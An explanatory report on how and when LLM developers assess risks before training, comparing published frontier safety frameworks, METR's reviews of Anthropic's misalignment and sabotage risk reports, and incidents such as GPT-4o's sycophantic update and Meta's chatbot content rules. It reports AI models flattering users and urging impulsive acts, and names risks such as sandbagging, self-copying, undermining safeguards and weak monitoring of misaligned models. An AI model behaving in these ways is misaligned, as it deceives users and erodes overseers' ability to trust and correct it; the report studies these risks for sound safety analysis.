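# Design-Stage Risk Assessment for Large Language Models

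## What design-stage risk assessment means and who says it is missing

Design-stage risk assessment is the practice of working out how a product could cause harm while its makers can still change what they are building. For a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the design stage comes before the main training run and again before each major change to training or features. Pre-deployment evaluation is a different activity, in which the developer tests a trained model before releasing it. Leading AI companies commonly publish the results of such tests, but their critics say that design-stage assessment is patchy or missing.

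Mylius (2025) makes the most careful version of the criticism in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes that others can check, and STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is one method of doing it. Mylius considered the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable, or "frontier", models. The policies mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but Mylius concluded that the companies "do not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying and analysing hazards".

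In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review by 29 researchers, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) claimed more broadly that "most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios". Their claim is about what organisations do, whereas Mylius had written about what they describe. It is a sweeping claim with no reference of its own, made at the end of a sentence about how unevenly developers document their models.

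*Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring AI in healthcare, describes developers' safety work on mental health as reactive, with companies addressing particular failures only after they appeared in real use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) study the literature on AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. They argue that too much of this literature relies on the inference that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. The paper criticizes the research literature and offers no evidence about what companies do internally.

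### How an LLM product gets made

A company building a general-purpose chatbot first has to decide who it is for. If anyone may use it, people in distress will, even if the designers did not have them in mind. *Alignment Plausibility* cites surveys in which around half of LLM users with an ongoing mental health condition turn to the models for help. The company can exclude these users later, but by then some will depend on the product, and cutting them off carries its own risk.

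The work then runs through six overlapping stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the science of general-purpose AI. In the first, developers gather text, images and other data from across the internet and filter it. Their choices about what to leave out are hard to change once a model has learned from the data. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but these are fragile and can have unintended effects on its other abilities.

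Developers have to settle a model's architecture before pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Changing the architecture afterwards means paying for a second run. As an example of what managers might weigh beforehand, Feakins and colleagues describe a new architecture that may perform better but obscure the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

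Post-training makes the base model usable, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The choice of what to reward matters because too much optimisation for human approval can make a model flattering or deceptive, and undoing that means repeating a stage that takes a lot of human labour.

Next, developers connect the model to an interface, to content filters and to tools such as memory or a web browser. They also decide whether the model may act without a person approving each step. Developers can easily withdraw that permission in software, but doing so becomes harder once customers have built products that depend on it.

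Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. At this stage, they can easily overlook the decision about which test questions to keep out of the training data. A model that has trained on the questions can score well without having the ability or restraint that the test should measure.

The next stage is release. A company can offer the model as an online service, which it can alter or switch off, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. After release, the developer continues to fine-tune the model, training it further on smaller datasets, and abilities accumulate from one round to the next. A decision to train on user signals such as thumbs-up ratings therefore carries over into later versions.

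Of these decisions, only releasing the weights is strictly irreversible. The others get harder to change over time, which is the usual engineering reason for assessing risks early. Early assessment is more complicated for LLMs because a developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that many serious harms emerge only after others have built the model into applications and deployed it at scale. An assessment made before training therefore has to rely on guesses about both the model's capabilities and these later harms.

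### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk assessment is older than AI. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The STPA definition, which suits software better, is a state of the system that leads to harm in bad enough circumstances. A wet shop floor is a hazard under both definitions. *Hazard and Risk*, from Canada's workplace safety centre, CCOHS, lists slips and falls as the harm. Under the stricter ISO/IEC wording, the fall is a "hazardous event" and the harm is the resulting injury, such as a broken wrist.

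Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose 1,000 customers a day cross the wet patch and one in 10,000 of them falls. The shop can expect a fall about every ten days. If it puts up a barrier and only ten people a day squeeze past, it can expect a fall about every 1,000 days. The floor is as wet as before, so the hazard remains, a point Ireland's Health and Safety Authority makes with the same example in *Hazard and Risk*. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk. Squeezing past the barrier is foreseeable misuse, which the shop does not intend but can reasonably expect.

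A risk category is a class of possible harm. For a bakery, injuries from falls are one category and burns from the oven are another. For an LLM, the categories include help with weapons, emotional harm to users and loss of privacy. Working through the categories forces a team to consider burns even if every complaint so far has been about falls.

ISO/IEC also rank the remedies. Safe design comes first (mend the leaking freezer), then guards (the barrier), then information for users (the yellow sign). Design ranks first because a protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards fail and people ignore signs. A rough equivalent for an LLM would be leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then filtering the finished model's output, then writing terms of use, though no training method is as dependable as mending a freezer. The ranking is still a reason to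 assess risks early, because a company can add a filter or a warning the week before launch but cannot redo the training data that late.

### The five stages of risk management

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five stages, adapted from the general international standards. In planning, a shop owner, for example, would decide what the assessment covers, such as customers and staff during opening hours, and how many falls to tolerate. Identification means walking around the premises to find hazards, such as a leaking freezer, an oven and a loose shelf. Analysis estimates how likely each hazard is to hurt someone and how badly. Evaluation compares those estimates with the limit set in planning. Mitigation reduces the risks that exceed the limit, and the owner then checks again.

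Risk identification commonly ends in a risk register, a list of the risks found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says the register should also document the search's scope, assumptions and methods, and the changes between versions. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether the team dismissed an unlisted risk or never considered it.

Sources disagree about where testing a trained model belongs in this scheme. Ziosi and colleagues put a developer's internal testing under analysis, as a way to learn more about risks that someone has already identified. By that division, a company that starts with tests has either skipped identification or taken its list of risks from elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts tests for dangerous capabilities as part of identification, along with forecasting and risk modelling. The first division seems more useful here,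 because a test can show how much a model helps with biological weapons only after someone has thought of that risk.

### Absent, unsystematic or unpublished

Critics make three allegations, which they often do not separate: that companies do no early analysis, that they do it unsystematically, and that they do not publish it. Mylius reports what companies do not describe, and elsewhere in the same paper asks whether frontier AI needs a more systematic approach than developers "currently use". The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), a statement from a nonprofit that grades AI companies, attributes the gap between leaders and stragglers to "limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes" and uneven evaluation. A company that discloses little will leave weak evidence of its processes even if they are systematic.

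The allegation that companies do not publish their hazard analyses is the easiest to check, because public documents can settle it. One public document setting out a company's method, the hazards it found and its reasons for excluding others would refute the allegation for that company. Mylius's finding, read literally, is an allegation of this kind, as is the observation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that most companies do not explain why they prioritised some risks and excluded others. Companies can have innocent reasons for not publishing, such as protecting trade secrets, so their silence is poor evidence of what they do in private. A good hazard analysis need not be public, but someone other than its makers must be able to check it, and an auditor or a regulator could do that under a confidentiality agreement.

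Judging whether the work is systematic requires either the register or testimony from people who do the work. With the register, an investigator could check whether the team went through every risk category and whether it had listed a hazard that later caused an incident. Some testimony exists, though it is not mainly about frontier laboratories. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks), found that they relied on individual judgement to spot risks because they lacked specific guidance. They were better at seeing risks close to their product's intended use than wider harms to society. Such analysis is unsystematic because the risks people catch depend on who takes part. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports a similar imbalance in published frameworks, which focus on what a model can do and how it tends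 to behave, and give less systematic attention to the setting in which people will use it.

The allegation that companies do no early analysis at all is the hardest to prove and very probably false. Proving it would require access to everything a company wrote, and a single dated record from before a training run would refute it. Developers filter harmful content out of training data, which presupposes that somebody thought about the harm beforehand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta uses threat modelling, the mapping of how a danger might come about, to anticipate misuse of its models, and Anthropic includes it in one of its deployment standards. Neither company's example shows when in development the work took place. Early safety thinking can also leave no record, as ISO/IEC remark that designers usually apply safe-design measures intuitively during preliminary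 design. The charge in *Alignment Plausibility* does not settle the matter either, because a company that fixes a failure only after release may have missed it or may have foreseen it and released the model anyway. Only internal documents or witnesses can show which happened.

Outside gradings of companies' risk assessment are less useful for judging design-stage work than their headings suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on public material and a company survey. Its best grade for risk assessment is a C+, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The six indicators behind the grade cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers push the model, trials of how much the model helps people do harm, outside review, outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws. All six concern a model or system that already exists, so a company with mediocre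 tests would get a poor grade even if its design-stage process were superb.

### Why the design stage comes back

"Early" also needs a reference point, because an LLM product, unlike a bridge, has several design stages. A developer may add memory to a chatbot a year after launch without changing the base model. This creates a new hazard, because something a user shared in confidence in one conversation can appear in another, perhaps while someone else is using the chatbot. Training the model with a new reward signal also changes the design, but less visibly, because the interface stays the same. A model that has learned to please its users may answer a person in crisis differently from the version that the company assessed.

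A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats risk identification for AI agents as continuous, but timing still matters. Mylius notes that the results of an early STPA analysis can serve as design requirements, while those of a later one become mitigations that the company has to add to what it has already built. For a new memory feature, early means before engineers decide what the system will store, which can be long after the model's first release.

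A risk register dated before pre-training would not show that a company assesses risks at the design stage if nobody revisited it when the rewards or features changed. But tests on a finished model count for more than the critics tend to allow, because this year's release is the starting point for next year's design. A company that uses its test results to plan the next model is doing some design-stage assessment, at least for the dangers it tested for.

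## What AI companies' published safety frameworks show

A company that assesses risks before it trains a model would most likely describe the procedure in its frontier safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic released its first in September 2023. A larger group of companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve have since done so. These frameworks show that companies do consider some dangers in advance, and Meta gives the fullest account of this. They also show that companies tend to choose dangers they know how to test for.

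### Two gradings of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) was published by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from a separate framework by Campos and colleagues that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The March 2026 version gives a reason and a suggested improvement for every score. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions a subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it and 25% for limited information. Only exemplary treatment earns 100%. Firm commitments score higher than statements that a company "may consider" something.

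The median score for risk identification is 16% on a rubric based on practices in older industries. Scores range from 7% for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32% for OpenAI. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47%, which is almost three times the median but still less than half marks. Since companies could improve this much by copying each other, the youth of the field cannot explain all of the low scores.

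Nine of the twelve companies track only two to four domains of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, score above 10% for explaining what they leave out. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of them lack mature methods. This makes the size of those risks uncertain, which is a weak reason to stop looking for them.

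Emotional harm to users and loss of privacy are missing from the usual list because the frameworks cover catastrophic risks. A company may well assess these everyday harms in a product review that its framework does not mention, so the low scores are not evidence of whether companies assess them. The scores do support the critics on catastrophic risks, where companies do not publicly commit to a systematic search.

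Companies score lowest on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, with every score between 0% and 10%. Stelling and colleagues looked mainly for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers in mind. They found no company that committed to it or to an alternative. Amazon and G42 indicate only that their testing may turn up something new. Testers can red-team a model only once it exists, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a company searched for new risks at the design stage. The lack of any alternative matters more here, because a team can hold a workshop about unfamiliar dangers long before it has a model.

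Risk modelling means describing the steps from a model's behaviour to a harm. Meta scores highest on it at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%, because both publish concrete scenarios. The other ten companies score between 4% and 29%. None of the twelve publishes probabilities or severities for its scenarios, and none scores above 10% for feeding red-teaming results back into its risk models, where they could inform later designs. All twelve score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

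A company scores points for having a commitment, whether or not the commitment is any good. For example, it earns points for setting a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says it will add safeguards, even if that threshold is far too high. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Some of the documents are also out of date, including the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, which is from May 2025. The study leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that made the promise at Seoul but had published no framework, so the results make the industry look better than it is.

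The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 draws on a wider range of evidence. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not yet published a full framework. The other five had published or updated theirs, but the Institute found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

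SaferAI scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20% overall, while the Institute ranks Google DeepMind third and Meta fourth. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only written commitments, and Meta makes more explicit ones about risk modelling and monitoring after release. Other gradings also count work such as safety research. Both methods could miss design-stage assessment, because SaferAI can detect it only where a company commits to it in writing, and the Institute's risk assessment indicators cover models that already exist.

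The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This matters for early assessment because finding a danger before training is useful only if the company can change its plans in response.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose risks

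Anthropic often revises its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. The latest version Anthropic lists is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The company publishes a marked-up copy with each revision, showing the changes.

Anthropic applies the policy in periodic risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic divides the danger into specific pathways and argues from eight claims that the risk is low. One claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient. Stating this premise explicitly is good practice because a reviewer can then challenge the argument by finding a pathway that Anthropic missed.

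But the report comes late by design-stage standards, because it assesses models that Anthropic had already trained, including Claude Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2". It includes a review before the company starts using a model internally, well ahead of public release. That timing matters because a model can do damage inside the company that made it, but by then the company has already chosen the training data and architecture. Anthropic lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If so, forecasts from smaller models could fail when they matter most, which gives a developer some reason to wait and assess the finished model.

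Reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards. The August report records changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Vague thresholds are a particular problem for early assessment, because a team cannot forecast whether a planned model will cross a threshold that isn't clearly defined.

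Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which SaferAI judged less comprehensive and did not score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both this document and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value in a fast-moving field, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the company has promised to do before it trains its next model.

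OpenAI leads in risk identification partly because it divides the risks of autonomous AI into narrower ones, such as models copying themselves, undermining safeguards or "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on tests). It also publishes its criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI does not explain why the risks it excludes fail these criteria.

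OpenAI's criteria require that a risk be measurable, which makes sense in a policy that ties safeguards to test results, since OpenAI cannot act on a threshold it cannot measure. But nobody can yet measure some of the risks most worth considering during design, such as how a new kind of memory will affect people who come to rely on it. The available tests therefore help determine OpenAI's list of risks, whereas in a hazard analysis the list of risks determines which tests a team needs.

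The Future of Life Institute has criticized OpenAI's timing, recommending that the company evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". It also wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Google DeepMind is the only company in SaferAI's study that covers all four domains the study suggests: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI that does machine learning research. It scores 43% for classifying known risks, second to OpenAI's 63%. By June 2026 it had updated its framework to include misalignment and internal deployment, which moves the assessment from public release to the company's own earlier use. Its commitments are weaker, and Stelling and colleagues found that it relies more than Meta on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute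 could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

### Meta's reference class

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the best counterexample to the critics. It starts with a stage called "anticipate", in which Meta outlines each frontier model's expected capabilities, intended uses, hoped-for benefits and expected computing needs. The outline also covers planned deployment, which can range from use by Meta's own staff to publishing the weights.

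Meta then compares this outline with existing models, its own and other companies', to find a "reference class" of similar ones. Throughout development, Meta uses this class to track the new model's performance, anticipate risks, and work out which assessments it needs and which safeguards might carry over. Suppose Meta plans a model with about the same computing power and coding ability as one that can already break into simple computer systems. The team should expect the new model to do so too, and can prepare harder hacking tests during training. If the model is outperforming its reference class halfway through training, the team has reason to test sooner.

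An estimate of the computing power a model will need is most useful before the training run, so Meta's comparison is design-stage work. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework already described the comparison in similar terms, so it predates the recent criticism. The new version improves the outline by adding planned deployment, because the same model is more dangerous when its weights are publicly available than when it runs behind a company's filters.

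Meta also works backwards from catastrophes. It names an outcome to prevent, then describes scenarios that could lead to it, the capabilities a model would need to contribute, and tests for those capabilities. One of its three cybersecurity outcomes is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or large financial losses. In the matching scenario, an AI system finds flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, at much lower cost. The relevant capability is finding and exploiting flaws in large, real code bases.

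Meta first tests a model's hacking ability with simple puzzles. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category of puzzle, with ten attempts allowed at each puzzle, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not deploy it as planned until it has undergone harder tests. A working attack on a critical flaw in a popular real program would confirm the rating. Readers can trace the reasoning from the harm to the 75% threshold, which they cannot do with most frameworks.

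Meta publishes eight such outcomes, in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It holds workshops with experts to look for new ones, and designs new tests if it finds any. SaferAI gave an earlier version of the framework a near-zero score for seeking unknown risks, which would be too harsh for this version. Meta says it leaves out nuclear weapons for now because the main obstacle to building them is getting the materials, which a chatbot cannot supply.

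For catastrophic risks, Meta comes close to disproving the claim that companies do not publish their hazard analyses. But it withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios, citing security, and says that the format of its threat modelling may vary, so outsiders can see what Meta found but could not repeat its analysis.

The framework is less impressive as a control on design. Meta does not say that anyone must approve the outline before training begins, or that a worrying reference class would change the training data or architecture. The formal risk rating depends on tests of a version of the model without safeguards, so Meta can assign it only after that version exists. The rating then determines what Meta must do before it deploys the model or, in the most serious cases, develops it further. The safeguards Meta describes in most detail are refusal training, input and output filters, and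 access restrictions, all of which developers can add late.

Later changes to a product get even less scrutiny. Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after "non-material" fine-tuning or the addition of tools. A change to a released model requires a new report if it materially increases the model's capabilities in areas of catastrophic risk or involves a large increase in computing power. A memory feature that reveals one person's confidences to another would probably meet neither condition, and neither would a new reward signal that makes the model flatter people in distress.

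Meta's criteria for including a risk have a similar effect. An outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible at present without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. It counts as plausible only if Meta can simulate a scenario for it, which is similar to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. Meta acknowledges that some serious harms unfold gradually and says that other safety processes address them. It also requires a risk review for new launches across the company. The framework does not describe these processes, though they may be thorough.

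According to the change log, Meta used to count a model as high or critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now counts one that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. This should put more models in those categories. But the response to a critical rating has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", so the rating is less likely to end a project.

It is harder to judge how the procedure works in practice. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework on 8 April, together with a safety report for a model called Muse Spark. Meta must have planned and trained Muse Spark before the framework came out, so readers cannot use it to judge how the revised procedure works from the start of a project. A model that Meta began planning after April 2026 will be a better test. Its report should include results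 for the reference class and, ideally, the original forecast, so that readers can compare the two.

### When outsiders see the unpublished material

All of this evidence concerns published documents. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. They defend their method by arguing that companies should publish these commitments anyway. That is a good reason to grade the documents, but a low grade is still not evidence of what happens inside a company.

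Companies have done both less and more than their frameworks describe. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave it almost no credit for seeking unknown risks because its framework did not mention the practice. SaferAI's reason was fair, since the paper might describe an experiment that Anthropic later abandoned, but the case shows that a framework can omit work a company has done.

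By June 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause unilaterally. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had already said that rules on releasing dangerous models might need to be accompanied by rules on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Rules on research speed could affect decisions made before a model exists, which a pause on releases does not.

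Letting outsiders read a company's unpublished material is a better way to test whether something it doesn't mention publicly is in fact absent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done this several times at Anthropic. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

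The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They attributed the level of risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

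The internal report confirms that Anthropic had more evidence than it published, and defenders of the companies can reasonably say that careful work goes on in private. But on monitoring, seeing more of the evidence made the reviewers think less of Anthropic's safeguards. An outsider who gives a company the benefit of the doubt on unpublished work could be as wrong as one who assumes that there is no such work.

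In the public version of its section on automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster.

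Unpublished material does not always make a company look worse. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), reviewers read an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They concluded that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. Outside review can also improve the public record. After examining Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

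Anthropic may not be typical, since a company that invites outside reviewers probably has less to hide than one that does not. The reviews also barely cover the design stage, because they examine models Anthropic had already trained and whether its arguments about those models are sound. METR could have found every argument sound without learning whether anyone at Anthropic had listed the hazards before training began.

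Access on those terms is possible at more than one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Reviewers with similar access could ask for the risk register as it stood on the day a training run started, and for any decisions about data, architecture or rewards that changed because of it. A company with a working design-stage process should be able to produce both.

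## What incidents show about risks missed in design

Outsiders rarely see a company's risk register, but some of the same information can come out after an incident, when companies publish post-mortems, journalists obtain internal rules, and regulators and plaintiffs demand documents. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what companies had considered beforehand.

A company can fail to deal with a risk in four ways. It may never have considered that category of risk, in which case a more systematic search would help. In the other three cases, the risk is already on the company's list, so a search would not help. A company that built no test for the risk needs a rule that every listed risk gets one. A company that launched after a test showed a problem needs a person with the power to stop a launch. A company that misjudged the risk needs an independent check on its judgement.

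None of the five cases provides evidence that the company had never thought of the type of harm involved. Grok's image editing and Anthropic's security tests come closest. In both, the company knew about the type of harm, but its assessment seems to have left out the system that caused it.

### A known risk without a test

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, makes this the best documented of the five cases.

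The cause was in post-training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

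The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. A team that assessed the changes one at a time might therefore have approved them all. To find the hazard, the team would have had to ask how the new signal would affect the influence of the old ones.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance. But it had no test for either that a new model had to pass before launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Nobody had told the staff who tried out the model by hand to look for sycophancy.

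Some of those testers nevertheless said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good results on its standard tests and a trial in which a small number of users liked the new version. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people can like a model that flatters them. One measure OpenAI uses in such trials is the thumbs-up rate, so it approved the model based partly on the same kind of data that had made it more sycophantic. The incident is therefore mainly a case of a risk that OpenAI considered but did not test for. OpenAI did overrule its testers, but they had only a vague complaint. A sycophancy test could have measured the problem, making it harder to dismiss.

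OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night after the launch and restored the previous version of the model over the following day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems of behaviour and personality block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative. These are improvements, but they apply to a model that is already trained. In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to refine its core training techniques, but the post-mortem contains no commitment to ask what behaviour a reward signal might encourage before adding it.

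One part of the episode does look like an incomplete search for risks. OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen less of this a year earlier. The shift mattered because flattery does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. A team that reviewed the product's uses again before each major update would have had a better chance of noticing the change.

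### Risks that companies considered and judged badly

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out what content was acceptable for Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to produce. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the version of the story in Global News.

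Meta's 200-page document of chatbot rules included a section on users who describe themselves as children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. They also allowed false medical information and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but the people building and training the chatbots used the document, so its examples could shape what the products did.

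Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, it called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said its policies prohibited content that sexualises children. It did not comment on the rule about demeaning people.

The public evidence does not show whether reviewers weighed these examples and accepted them, or whether several departments failed to notice that they contradicted Meta's policy. A broader search for risk categories would not have helped in either case, because Meta had already given this one its own section. The risk had been identified, but the evaluation stage of the five-stage risk management process failed. A reporter then objected to what the company's reviewers had let through, which is a good argument for having someone outside the product team read such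 rules before they take effect.

Meta also had reason to expect children among its users. In a letter urging the company to keep minors off its chatbots, Senator Edward Markey pointed out that its content rules repeatedly used children in their examples, even though Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms. Meta's later framework for catastrophic risks leaves gradual harms to other processes. The content rules partly show how the company was handling some everyday harms in 2025, and they suggest that careful work on weapons and cyberattacks does not indicate how well a company handles other risks.

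The lawsuits over self-harm concern a similar judgement, but most of the evidence consists of allegations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the dangers.

Part of the dispute concerns OpenAI's guidelines for training the model. TIME reported that in July 2022 they required ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. Before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, OpenAI changed them so that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", though they still forbade it to encourage self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, alleges that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

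The wording of the guidelines is evidence that OpenAI considered self-harm at least twice, but not of the motive that Edelson alleges. A company could reasonably drop a flat refusal because it can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But a model that keeps talking needs to respond well throughout the conversation, and this family describes a conversation that went on for months. OpenAI's post-mortem on sycophancy mentions launch tests on questions about suicide, but not whether they covered exchanges that long. The company's internal records could show whether they did, and the lawsuit may make those records public.

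OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in a court filing that Raine misused the chatbot, broke its terms of service and ignored its repeated suggestions to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). Even if that argument succeeds on liability, it would be a poor reason to leave such cases out of a risk assessment, because a distressed teenager who ignores the terms of service is a standard example of foreseeable misuse.

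It would also be a mistake to treat this death as a result of the sycophantic update, which OpenAI released two weeks after it.

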